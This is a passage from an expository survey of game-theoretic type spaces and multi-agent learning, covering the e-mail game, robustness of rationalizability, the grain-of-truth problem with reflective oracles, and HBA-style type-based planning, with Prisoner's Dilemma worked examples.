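The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange. When there is a stag, the first 20 messages all arrive about 82% of the time. Row and Column then both know that there is a stag, both know that the other knows, and so on for about twenty steps. They still defect and get 2 each. A more reliable network wouldn't help, because however rarely messages go missing, a player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message was lost than that the reply was.

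The players after 20 messages are very close to players with common knowledge of the stag, in the sense in which finite games approximate all others. A designer who treats them as the same could expect cooperation and get 0. One remedy is a stricter measure of closeness. Hellwig (2016) showed that the correspondence between belief hierarchies and distributions over types also holds under two stricter measures. Other researchers had introduced both so that types that count as close also behave similarly. But a designer who uses them has to get beliefs right at every order, including orders that nobody could ask a player about.

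### How far predictions survive small errors

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) showed that the e-mail game is an example of a more general phenomenon. An action is *rationalizable* if a player can justify it by a belief that the others choose actions they can justify in the same way. When friendly players give each other a 0.9 chance of being friendly, cooperating and defecting are both rationalizable, since each makes sense for a player who expects friendly co-players to do the same.

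According to the theorem, a very small change to a type's beliefs can make any one of its rationalizable actions the only rationalizable one, and it stays the only one under further small changes. So near the friendly player, who could either cooperate or defect, there is a type that must cooperate and another that must defect. Economists often choose between several equilibria with an extra principle, such as that players will settle on the one with the higher payoff for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz concluded that a prediction is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable strategies, and one could have made such a prediction without the extra principle.

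Weinstein and Yildiz proved a similar result for infinitely repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting guarantees at least 1 point per round, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1 point is the only rationalizable result for some slightly altered pair of types. This is true even if those types believe that the payoffs in each round are common knowledge.

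The 2007 theorem assumes that almost any payoffs are possible. For instance, some player far up the chain of beliefs must suspect that cooperating might be dominant for someone. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argued that this makes the test stricter than necessary in many settings, because players often have some common knowledge about payoffs. If it is common knowledge that an action is never dominant, we can ignore types who think it might be. Some predictions, such as that an exploiter defects, hold even without such knowledge.

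### Beliefs that admit no universal space

The construction depends on what we take a belief to be. If beliefs are probabilities, Kolmogorov's theorem applies when Θ meets certain requirements. These are usually stated as a notion of distance between the members of Θ and some technical conditions on it (Oyama, *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, 2015). Any finite Θ meets them. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proves that a universal type space exists even without these requirements, but "universal" then no longer means that every coherent hierarchy corresponds to a type.

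If players simply know things or don't, with no probabilities, there is no universal space, as Heifetz and Samet showed in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998). This is because probabilities settle questions about infinitely many statements that knowledge leaves open. Suppose we have an endless list of statements and know, for every *n*, how probable Row thinks it is that the first *n* are all true. The limit of those probabilities is how probable he thinks it is that the whole list is true. But if we only know, for every *n*, that he considers it possible that the first *n* are all true, we can't tell whether he considers it possible that the whole list is true. We have to add this as a further level above all the finite ones, and the same problem recurs at higher levels without end.

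Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a different obstacle in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006). They say that a player *assumes* something if it is the player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? If she does, the assumption she attributes to him is correct, so she should not think it wrong. If she doesn't, that assumption is incorrect, so she should think it wrong. Both answers lead to a contradiction, so no model can contain this combination of beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that if players can express their beliefs in a language that includes first-order logic, every model leaves out some belief that can be stated in that language.

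Mertens and Zamir avoid this problem because their types assign probabilities only to a restricted collection of events. If players must instead assign a probability to every set of states, there is no universal type space, according to *Finitely Additive Beliefs*.

### Reasoners who stop early

Real reasoners form beliefs about each other's beliefs only up to some order. If Row has never wondered what Column thinks he believes about her, he has no third-order belief, which is different from having an uncertain one. Every type in the universal type space has beliefs of all orders, so no type in it represents Row accurately.

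This can change the predictions completely. In the e-mail game, the argument for defecting after *n* messages has about *n* steps. Suppose neither player follows it for more than five steps, and each otherwise expects the other to cooperate once they both know about the stag. After 20 messages, they cooperate and get 4 each, while the model with unlimited reasoning predicts that they defect and get 2 each. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) connects this to the theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz. If players may have limited powers of reasoning, several outcomes can each survive small changes in beliefs. A designer therefore needs to know how far co-players reason, at least in games like this one.

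### Policies that learn about each other

When two agents meet many times, each can put a prior directly on the policies the other might follow, without having to work out what the other wants or believes. It can then update this prior after every round and choose the actions that maximise its expected payoff. A similar problem arises when both agents do this, because the policy one agent ends up following may not be one the other considered possible.

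We can see how this happens in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that goes on forever, where each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the round before. These weights add up to 10, so the totals for Always Defect and Tit for Tat are the same as in the ten-round table. Row gives probability 1/3 each to Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat would earn him 23 on average, and Always Defect would earn him 21.

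He can do better by testing his co-player. He defects in round one. If Column defects too, he keeps defecting. If she cooperates, he cooperates in round two. If she then cooperates again, she is playing Always Cooperate, and he can exploit her by defecting from then on. If she defects in round two, she is playing Tit for Tat, and he can cooperate with her from then on. This earns 25.8 on average and is his best response, but it is not one of the three policies.

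Column considers the same three policies but gives Tit for Tat a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. For her, testing isn't worth the retaliation, so she starts by cooperating. Row defects in round one. Always Defect is the only policy on her list that does this, so she becomes certain of it and defects in round two. Row, following his test, cooperates. No policy on Column's list defects first and then cooperates, so she gave this sequence a probability of zero, and updating on it would require dividing by zero.

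An agent's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to what the agent's co-players actually do, and Column's prior lacks one. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a class of policies that is large enough to be interesting and in which every agent's prior still has a grain of truth when all the agents reason over the class. The class must contain the agents' best responses to their own beliefs about it.

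Adding Row's test to the list doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Once Column considers Row's policy possible, her beliefs change, and her best response may change too. Row may not have considered her new policy possible. If he adds it, his best response may change, and so on. The class therefore has to contain all these best responses from the start.

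Including every policy doesn't work either, because an endless game has more policies than a prior can give positive probability to. The policies, like the real numbers, can't all be put in a numbered list.

### What the grain of truth guarantees

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer stated the problem in 1993 and showed why a solution would be valuable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorem. It assumes that the players repeat a game forever, and that each sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs. Each maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs about the others' policies, which it treats as independent. These beliefs must give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability, which they do if they contain a grain of truth. Then, for every ε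 > 0, the players will almost certainly, from some time on, behave approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing policy.

The proof relies on such players learning to predict each other. Once a player's predictions are nearly right, its best response to its beliefs is nearly a best response to what the others are actually doing. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

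The speed of learning depends on the prior. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the total prediction error has an upper limit proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the truth. Lowering *w* from 1% to one in a million only triples the limit, so even a very small prior probability is useful.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If Row meets another Row who plans the same test, both defect in round one. Each becomes certain that the other is Always Defect, and they defect forever. All their predictions are correct and they play as they would in a Nash equilibrium, but each gets a total of 10 points when both could have had 30. Neither learns that the other would have cooperated in round two after seeing cooperation in round one.

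Kalai and Lehrer also gave an example of a class that contains the best response to any beliefs about its members. Each policy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no chosen round and defects only after someone else has. After the first defection, every co-player in the class will defect for good, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, the only decision is when to defect first, if ever, and the class has a policy for each choice. But as Wyeth and colleagues note, this works only for a single known game. The class also leaves out Tit for Tat, which resumes cooperating after its co-player does.

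### Nachbar's impossibility result

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that many larger classes must fail. His argument is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Row and Column each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ.

Suppose Row's best response to his beliefs involves no randomness. Column could follow a policy that works out what Row will show and always shows the opposite. If Row's beliefs are broad enough to include this policy, he should eventually learn to predict it. He should then match Column's choice and win, but he loses every round. So either he does not learn to predict Column or he is not playing a best response.

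In the form that Wyeth and colleagues report, Nachbar's result covers repeated games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, and in which it helps to know the other's move in advance. In these games, no class of policies can satisfy all of the following:

- every agent learns to predict the others;
- the class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions;
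- for every policy that randomises, the class contains one that doesn't and that always chooses an action to which the random policy gives more than some minimum probability;
- every agent always has a policy in the class that is within ε of a best response.

The result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is dominant in each round, so it doesn't conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's example. Finding a large class that also works for other games requires giving up one of the four conditions.

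### Reflective oracles

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed such a class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). If Row's program predicts Column by running her program, and hers predicts Row by running his, neither will ever finish. The paper avoids this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query. Each query specifies a program, an input, an output and a probability *p*. The oracle returns yes if the program, given that input, will produce that output with a probability greater than *p*, and no if the probability is less than *p*. If the two are equal, it may return a random answer. The program specified in the query may itself query the oracle.

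The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output heads than tails, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A definite answer would always be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case a random answer is allowed.

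The class consists of all policies that a program can compute with access to the oracle and a source of random bits, including every policy that an ordinary program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains a policy that represents uncertainty over the whole class, with positive weight on every member. An agent can use this policy as its belief about each co-player. The agent's best response is also in the class, because a program can find it by asking the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle's answer determines the action, possibly at random. This randomness is why very impatient players in matching pennies end up showing each side about half the time. Nachbar's result does not apply to the class, because it contains random policies that no deterministic policy in the class can imitate in the way his third condition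 requires.

The 2016 paper mainly concerned agents that don't know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, so they supply one. They also give a more complete proof for unknown games. A Bayesian agent in an unknown game may never learn enough, because it may think exploring is too dangerous. The agents therefore use *Thompson sampling*. Each agent picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1.

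These results need strong assumptions. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning an ordinary program can produce successive guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. More importantly, all the agents must use the same oracle, and many are possible because the definition leaves open how to treat programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and hard to justify. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

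The solution also depends on exact ties. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if we add a small random number to each payoff in a game like matching pennies, the two actions will almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs. Rational players then don't randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the agents' beliefs enough to make the expected payoffs exactly equal. This removes the contradiction but gives no reason to think agents without a shared oracle would reach exactly equal expected payoffs.

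### Agents that predict themselves

In the earlier constructions, an agent predicts its environment, which includes its co-players, but treats its own policy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues instead give the agent a prior over whole *universes*, each of which contains both the agent and its environment. The agent therefore also predicts its own actions and, like the agents in Treutlein's model, can treat them as evidence about similar agents. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. If such agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own actions relate to the others'. This isn't always a Nash equilibrium, and the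 objection to dependency equilibria applies to it too.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth, and also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. This predictor averages over all programs of a certain kind, with more weight on simpler ones. Because these programs can query the predictor itself, the possibilities it averages over include a universe containing agents that use it. Reflective oracles can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, whereas the new predictor leaves those programs out of its forecasts.

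The alternative requires all agents to have the same prior, while reflective oracles allow different ones. An agent can also consult the predictor only a limited number of times before each action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

The shared prior is most plausible for agents with a common origin, such as several AI agents that run on the same underlying model. Designers usually can't assume it when their agents will meet unknown co-players. Trading programs that different groups built years apart, for example, share neither a prior nor an oracle. An agent that has to work with them needs a class of policies small enough to compute with, so some co-players may fall outside that class.

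## Types as programs and as parameter settings

In practice, a designer can make the class of policies small enough to compute with by guessing a short list and letting the agent narrow it down during play.

### Planning against a list of guesses

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) turned this idea into a general algorithm, *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* (HBA). It combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's planning method, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. The types are policy types, each written as a program that may reason about the agent using HBA.

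Let H be the history so far, P(θ) the prior probability of type θ, and π(b | H, θ) the probability that type θ takes action b after H. The agent's updated probability for θ, its *posterior*, is

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the types on the list. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to each action the co-player actually took. The expected payoff of an action a is then

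E(a | H) = Σ Pr(θ | H) · Σ π(b | H, θ) · [u(a, b) + γ · V(H, a, b)].

The first sum runs over types and the second over the co-player's actions. The agent's payoff for this round is u(a, b), and γ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. V(H, a, b) is the expected payoff of the agent's best next action after a and b are added to the history. The full formula also averages over chance events in the environment. The agent takes the action with the highest E.

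The result depends on whether the agent also updates its beliefs inside the futures it imagines. In the original version, it plans with its current posterior throughout. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), it instead updates the posterior along every imagined future, so it can take into account what it would learn from an action.

We can compare the two versions in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent gives Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat a probability of 1/3 each, weights all rounds equally and knows that round ten is the last. With fixed beliefs, it plans as if a new co-player arrived every round. Defecting earns 1 extra point now but lowers the chance of cooperation in the next round from 2/3 to 1/3, which loses 3 × 1/3 = 1 point, so the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting until the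 last round. With updated beliefs, the best plan begins with Row's test from the endless Prisoner's Dilemma: defect once, then cooperate if the co-player did. This plan earns 39 points against Always Cooperate, 10 against Always Defect and 29 against Tit for Tat, an average of 26. The best plan that starts with cooperation earns an average of 25.3.

### Three listed co-players and an unlisted one

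An agent that always cooperates can't fully distinguish the three co-players. It can identify Always Defect after round one, but the other two cooperate with it in every round, so each keeps a probability of 1/2 however long the game lasts. Telling those two apart requires a defection, as in Row's test.

Now the co-player is Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The agent still has only its three types. It defects once, as its best plan requires, and then cooperates again. The last three columns of the table give the probability of each type after the round.

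| Round | Agent | Grim | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round two, the agent is certain that it faces Tit for Tat. In round three, Tit for Tat would have returned the agent's cooperation, but Grim defects. Every type on the list now has a likelihood of zero. Like Column in the endless game, the agent can't update its beliefs, because its prior lacked a grain of truth.

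The test itself caused the loss, because Grim would have cooperated with a steady cooperator for all ten rounds, which is worth 30 points. The agent judged the test by its effect on the three listed co-players, so it didn't consider that the test might provoke a fourth.

The simplest repair is to assume that every type makes a mistake in 1% of rounds. After round three, Always Defect and Tit for Tat each have a probability of just under 50%, since each has made one "mistake", and Always Cooperate has 0.5%. If the agent cooperates once more and Grim defects again, Always Defect rises to 99%. This is the wrong type, but it now predicts Grim perfectly, so the agent rightly defects for the remaining six rounds. It can't recover the cooperation it lost, and it ends with 10 points.

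Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a different fix, which is to add the probabilities a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. A single zero then can't eliminate a type. After round three, the sums are 1 for Always Cooperate and 2 for each of the others, so the posterior is 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. They also give recent rounds more weight, so the agent can adapt when a co-player changes its behaviour.

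Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested this version on visitors to a London science exhibition in 2012. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 186 people played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against an algorithm that learns how often the other player takes each action. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 5 points instead of 4. HBA had five types, including Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and a version of Tit for Tat that retaliates only after two defections. The two algorithms earned about the same, but people earned more against HBA. In over 28% of HBA's games, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other algorithm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this cooperation to HBA planning for how its actions would affect the human's later choices.

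Judging by HBA's beliefs, people used 4.45 types per game on average and kept each for about five rounds. This is limited evidence that people switched types, because a person who followed one complicated rule that wasn't on the list would also match one type for a while and then another.

### When beliefs converge

Albrecht and colleagues asked when HBA's beliefs become correct, assuming the list contains the co-player's true type. Their first result extends the theorem of Kalai and Lehrer to games with a changing environment. The agent's forecasts eventually come as close to the truth as we like if the co-player keeps one type throughout, every listed type starts with a positive probability, and the agent multiplies likelihoods.

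An agent can forecast a co-player's moves correctly without knowing its type. An agent that always cooperates predicts Tit for Tat perfectly while giving it a probability of only 1/2. Sometimes even testing the co-player can't reveal its type. In one example, both possible co-players return cooperation, but after a defection one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent starts with equal priors and defects once, and the co-player never cooperates again. The probability of the more easily provoked type rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

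Multiplying fails if the co-player's type changes. Suppose the type is drawn at random each round, with Always Cooperate and Always Defect equally likely. Once the agent has seen both cooperation and defection, both types have probability zero. Adding works because each type's sum grows in proportion to how often that type appears.

But adding can fail when the type is fixed. Suppose the list contains Always Cooperate and a player who tosses a coin each round, and the co-player is Always Cooperate. After *n* rounds the sums are *n* and *n*/2, so the agent gives Always Cooperate a probability of 2/3 however long it watches. Multiplying would soon bring that probability close to 1. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding finds the true proportions if, in the long run, the listed types almost never choose the same action and almost never randomise. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat break the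 first condition whenever the agent cooperates.

The types of different co-players may also be correlated. Suppose there are two types, and two co-players each have either type half the time but never the same type as each other. An agent that tracks them separately will give all four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two that never occur. Tracking combinations solves this under the same conditions as before, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of co-players. With ten types and five co-players, there are 100,000 combinations.

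### When a wrong list still works

The list of types doesn't always have to include the true ones. In one of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, three players collected food on a 10 × 10 grid, and some items needed several players to lift them. The types on HBA's list could see the whole grid. Its actual teammates had limited sight or were learning algorithms, and some changed type at random, so none of their true types was on the list. HBA still earned more than twice as much per time step as each of three standard learning algorithms, and more than three times as much when it used the additive posterior with greater weight on recent events.

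Albrecht and colleagues use a small example to show that a wrong list of types can be harmless or can keep the agent from ever succeeding. The agent has to choose the same action as a co-player who alternates left, right, left, right. Suppose one listed type always goes right and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both predict right in round two, so the agent succeeds by then however it weighs the two types. Suppose instead that the only listed type alternates right, left, right, left. The agent then makes the wrong choice every round while expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a list *critical* if it can trap the agent in a situation where success is still possible but the agent's beliefs always prevent it.

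They compare the agent with an ideal version that always knows the co-players' types. If the list isn't critical, the following hold:

- If the ideal agent might finish the task, so might the real one, as long as it only takes actions that could really lead to success.
- If the ideal agent is certain to finish, so is the real one, as long as it only enters situations the ideal agent might enter.
- If neither agent cares how long the task takes, both have the same chance of finishing, as long as the real one only takes actions the ideal one might take.

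A stronger condition also covers speed. If we can group situations so that both agents move between the groups with the same probabilities, they have the same chance of finishing by any deadline. Software for checking such conditions exists. But all of these comparisons require the true types, so a designer can use them to try out a list on known co-players but not to certify it for strangers. They also treat success as all or nothing, so they don't measure how many points an agent loses by using a wrong list in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where Grim reduced 30 points to 10.

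During play, an agent can't tell from its posterior that every type on its list is wrong, because the posterior only compares the listed types with each other. Suppose one type cooperates with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.9, while the co-player decides by tossing a coin. The agent becomes almost certain of the 0.8 type because 0.8 is closer to the true probability of 0.5. To catch such errors, Albrecht and colleagues have the agent generate artificial histories from its hypothesis and check whether the real history would be unusual among them. A player who cooperates with probability 0.8 would do so about 80 times in 100 rounds, and almost never as few as 50. An agent that rejects its types this way can try new ones or switch to a cautious policy.

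### Types that contain beliefs

A policy type can describe how a co-player reacts to events, but someone has to write down every reaction in advance. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduces *interactive POMDPs*, which derive the reactions from beliefs and preferences. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent that acts in a world it can't fully see. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about which models describe the other agents.

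Some of these models are simple programs, like those in HBA. The others are types consisting of a belief and a *frame*. The frame specifies the agent's possible actions and observations, how actions change the world, how reliable the observations are, and the agent's payoffs and how it weighs them over time. The frame stays fixed while the belief changes with each observation. The confident and doubtful friendly players in the Stag Hunt could share a frame and differ only in belief.

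Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door is worth 10, opening the tiger's door −100, and listening −1. Each time the agent listens, it hears a growl that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one round left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. Starting from even odds, one growl makes it 85% sure, and two from the same side make it 97% sure.

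In the version for two agents, the tiger may move whenever either agent opens a door. If the other agent opens one between the two growls, the first growl becomes worthless and the first agent's confidence is back to 85%. Whether this happens depends on the other agent's belief, because with the same frame, an agent will listen if it has no idea where the tiger is and open a door if it feels sure. The first agent therefore has to work out what the other has probably heard. It can also hear doors creak, though not perfectly. An agent using an ordinary POMDP would treat the other agent as noise that moves the tiger with a fixed probability, and couldn't learn more about that agent during the game.

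The other agent may hold beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, which brings back the regress. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, reasoning at level *l* requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand problems, each of which can be very hard by itself. An agent may also fail to predict a co-player that reasons at a higher level than it does.

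Unlike the old records in the Stag Hunt, these types can be used to predict how a co-player will respond to new information. Each type describes a co-player that chooses the best action given its beliefs, but leaves out its processing speed and memory. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say a more complete type could include these, but would be more complex.

### Parameters within a type

Many policies differ only by degree. For example, *Generous Tit for Tat* behaves like Tit for Tat but forgives a defection with some probability *g*. A designer who wants to allow for 100 values of *g* could list 100 policies, but the agent would have to store and run all of them. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) instead keeps one copy of each type with a current estimate of its parameters. After every observation, the agent revises the estimates for some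 or all of the types and then updates its beliefs about which type the other agent is.

Identifying a co-player's type depends on estimating its parameters, because a bad estimate can make the right type look wrong. Suppose the co-player is Generous Tit for Tat, which forgives each defection with probability *g* = 0.3, and it forgives three of the agent's ten defections. If the agent estimates *g* at 0.01, those ten responses are about a thousand times more likely under a coin tosser than under the true type. With the correct estimate, they are about twice as likely under the true type.

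Albrecht and Stone tested their method on another food-collecting game. Each teammate belonged to one of four types, two that chose their own targets and two that followed others. Each type's parameters were the player's skill and the distance and angle of its vision. The small version had two players on a 10 × 10 grid, and the large one had three players on a 15 × 15 grid. Each method played 500 games of each version. An agent that was given the true type's parameters collected all the food in time in 98% of small games and 79% of large ones. An agent that used fixed random values did so in 71% and 41%, often failing because it kept repeating a useless action without detecting that its predictions were wrong.

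Albrecht and Stone compared three ways of estimating the parameters. The one that needs the least computation adjusts the estimate in whichever direction makes the latest action more likely. The second needs more computation and keeps an approximate probability distribution over each parameter. The third needs the most and searches for the values that best explain the whole history. This search completed the most games but took about 1 second per update, compared with 0.05 seconds for the approximate distributions, which Albrecht and Stone considered the best compromise. Updating a single type after each observation worked about as well as updating all four and took roughly a quarter of the time.

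The agents remained poor at recognising types. In the small game, the agent with the correct parameters ended with an average belief of 0.975 in the true type. The search reached only 0.482, or 0.574 with more computation, and the approximate distributions reached 0.401. Random parameters gave 0.314, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four types. Yet by the end, agents using any of the methods were typically over 90% confident in some type, often the wrong one.

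Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also doesn't apply when the agent spreads its belief smoothly over all values of a continuous parameter such as *g*, because each exact value then has a probability of zero. Albrecht and Stone point out that the theorem concerns forecasts of the entire infinite future, which is more than most applications need. In the simple case they discuss, where the only unknown is a constant probability of choosing one action, estimates can still approach the true value.

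### Memory-one strategies

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, four parameters can describe many well-known policies. A *memory-one* policy specifies the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and ignores earlier rounds. We can therefore picture it as a point in a four-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. In the table, CD means that the player using the policy cooperated and the other player defected.

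| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | *g* | 1 | *g* |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin tosser | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last action after earning 3 or 4 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. Grim never cooperates again once it has defected, but it still fits in the cube because its own last action is enough to determine that it keeps defecting. The cube's 16 corners are the policies that never randomise, and every mixture of probabilities lies between them.

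Grim differs from Tit for Tat only in the third number, which mattered in round three of the earlier example. An agent that works with the whole cube would have coped better with that surprise. Suppose it starts by considering all values of each number equally likely. If the co-player has cooperated *c* times in the *n* rounds that followed a given outcome, the agent's estimate for that outcome is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three rounds with Grim, its estimates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, and no possibility has dropped to zero. The agent can learn to predict Grim's moves from here, but because Grim will never cooperate again, it will never see what Grim does after mutual cooperation.

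The cube also contains policies that few designers would think to list. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some memory-one policies force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used here, one such policy is (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0). It retaliates like Tit for Tat but also defects in 2/7 of the rounds in which Tit for Tat would cooperate. Its average payoff always exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by twice as much as the other player's does. An agent that always cooperates with it earns 15/7, or about 2.1 points per round, while the policy earns 23/7, or about 3.3. Cooperating is still the agent's best response in the long run, because the agent can raise its own payoff only by raising the policy's twice as much.

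Types with similar parameters can produce very different results. Two Tit for Tat players who never make mistakes earn 3 points per round. If each takes the wrong action 1% of the time, their parameters change by only 0.01. But one mistake starts a long series of alternating retaliation, and a second can lead to mutual defection. In an endless game, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and the players average 2 points per round. Over ten rounds the effect is small, because they make no mistakes about 82% of the time.

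The cube leaves out the opening move, which requires a fifth number. It also leaves out policies that depend on more than the previous round, such as the version of Tit for Tat that waits for two defections, and policies that change as the final round approaches. A policy that depends on the previous two rounds requires 16 numbers, and one that depends on the previous three requires 64, so the agent needs many more observations to estimate them.

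### Limits on computation

Two co-players with the same preferences and beliefs may still act differently because one can plan further ahead. Suppose a self-interested player knows it is playing against Tit for Tat. If it considers only the current round, it defects, because that earns 4 points instead of 3. If it considers two rounds, it cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round, because that earns 3 + 4 = 7 points, while defecting now would earn at most 4 + 1 = 5.

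*Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) defines a type entirely by such limits. It studies teams whose members share one payoff function but differ in capability, for example in how many moves ahead they can search. Capabilities are ranked from weak to strong, and a player can work out what a weaker player would do but not what a stronger one would do. After seeing a teammate's move, a player considers each capability up to its own and rules out those for which the move wouldn't have been optimal. If a capability would have made several moves optimal, the player lowers the probability of that capability accordingly.

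The scale also avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs. A stronger player can calculate exactly what a weaker teammate believes by leaving out the capabilities that the teammate can't consider. A weaker player treats every stronger teammate as if it were as weak as itself, and the stronger one can predict this too. Jin and colleagues proved that these beliefs stay consistent as the game continues. When players see the game slightly differently, ruling out capabilities entirely becomes unreliable, so they gradually lower a capability's probability according to how bad the observed moves would have been for a player with that capability.

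In one game, two players take turns moving a single figure. Valuable coins lie beyond a wall of fire, and the players lose 2 points for each turn the figure spends in the fire. Two experts that plan 20 moves ahead cross the fire and score 1,490. Two novices that plan 2 moves ahead can't see the coins, so they stay where they are and score 0. If an expert wrongly assumes that a novice partner can see the coins too, the expert moves the figure into the fire, the novice moves it back out, and they repeat this until their score reaches −20. An expert that considers the novice's capability makes this mistake only once, for a score of −2.

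The benefit was less clear in a team version of checkers. Over 960 games against otherwise identical teams, teams whose expert inferred its partner's search depth won more games than they lost, but the margin was only 3.3% of all games. If few games are drawn, chance can easily produce a difference of that size. The advantage rose from 1.0% when the depths differed by 2 to 6.4% when they differed by 4, then fell to 4.4% when they differed by 6.

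Capability types suit teammates whose goals are known. They leave out conflicting preferences, so a defector who can't see the benefits of cooperation would look the same as one who doesn't want them. The single scale also excludes pairs in which each player is better at a different thing, such as when one plans further ahead and the other remembers more.

### Learned descriptions

All the approaches so far need a person to decide how agents may differ. A neural network can instead learn a description of each agent from recorded play. One part, the *encoder*, compresses some of the agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, or vector. Another part uses the vector to predict what the agent will do next. The designer trains both parts together on many agents, so the vector comes to contain whatever helps with prediction. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built such a system in *Machine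 Theory of Mind* (2018). For artificial agents moving around small grids, their network summarised each agent's earlier episodes and used the summary to predict the agent's behaviour in a new episode.

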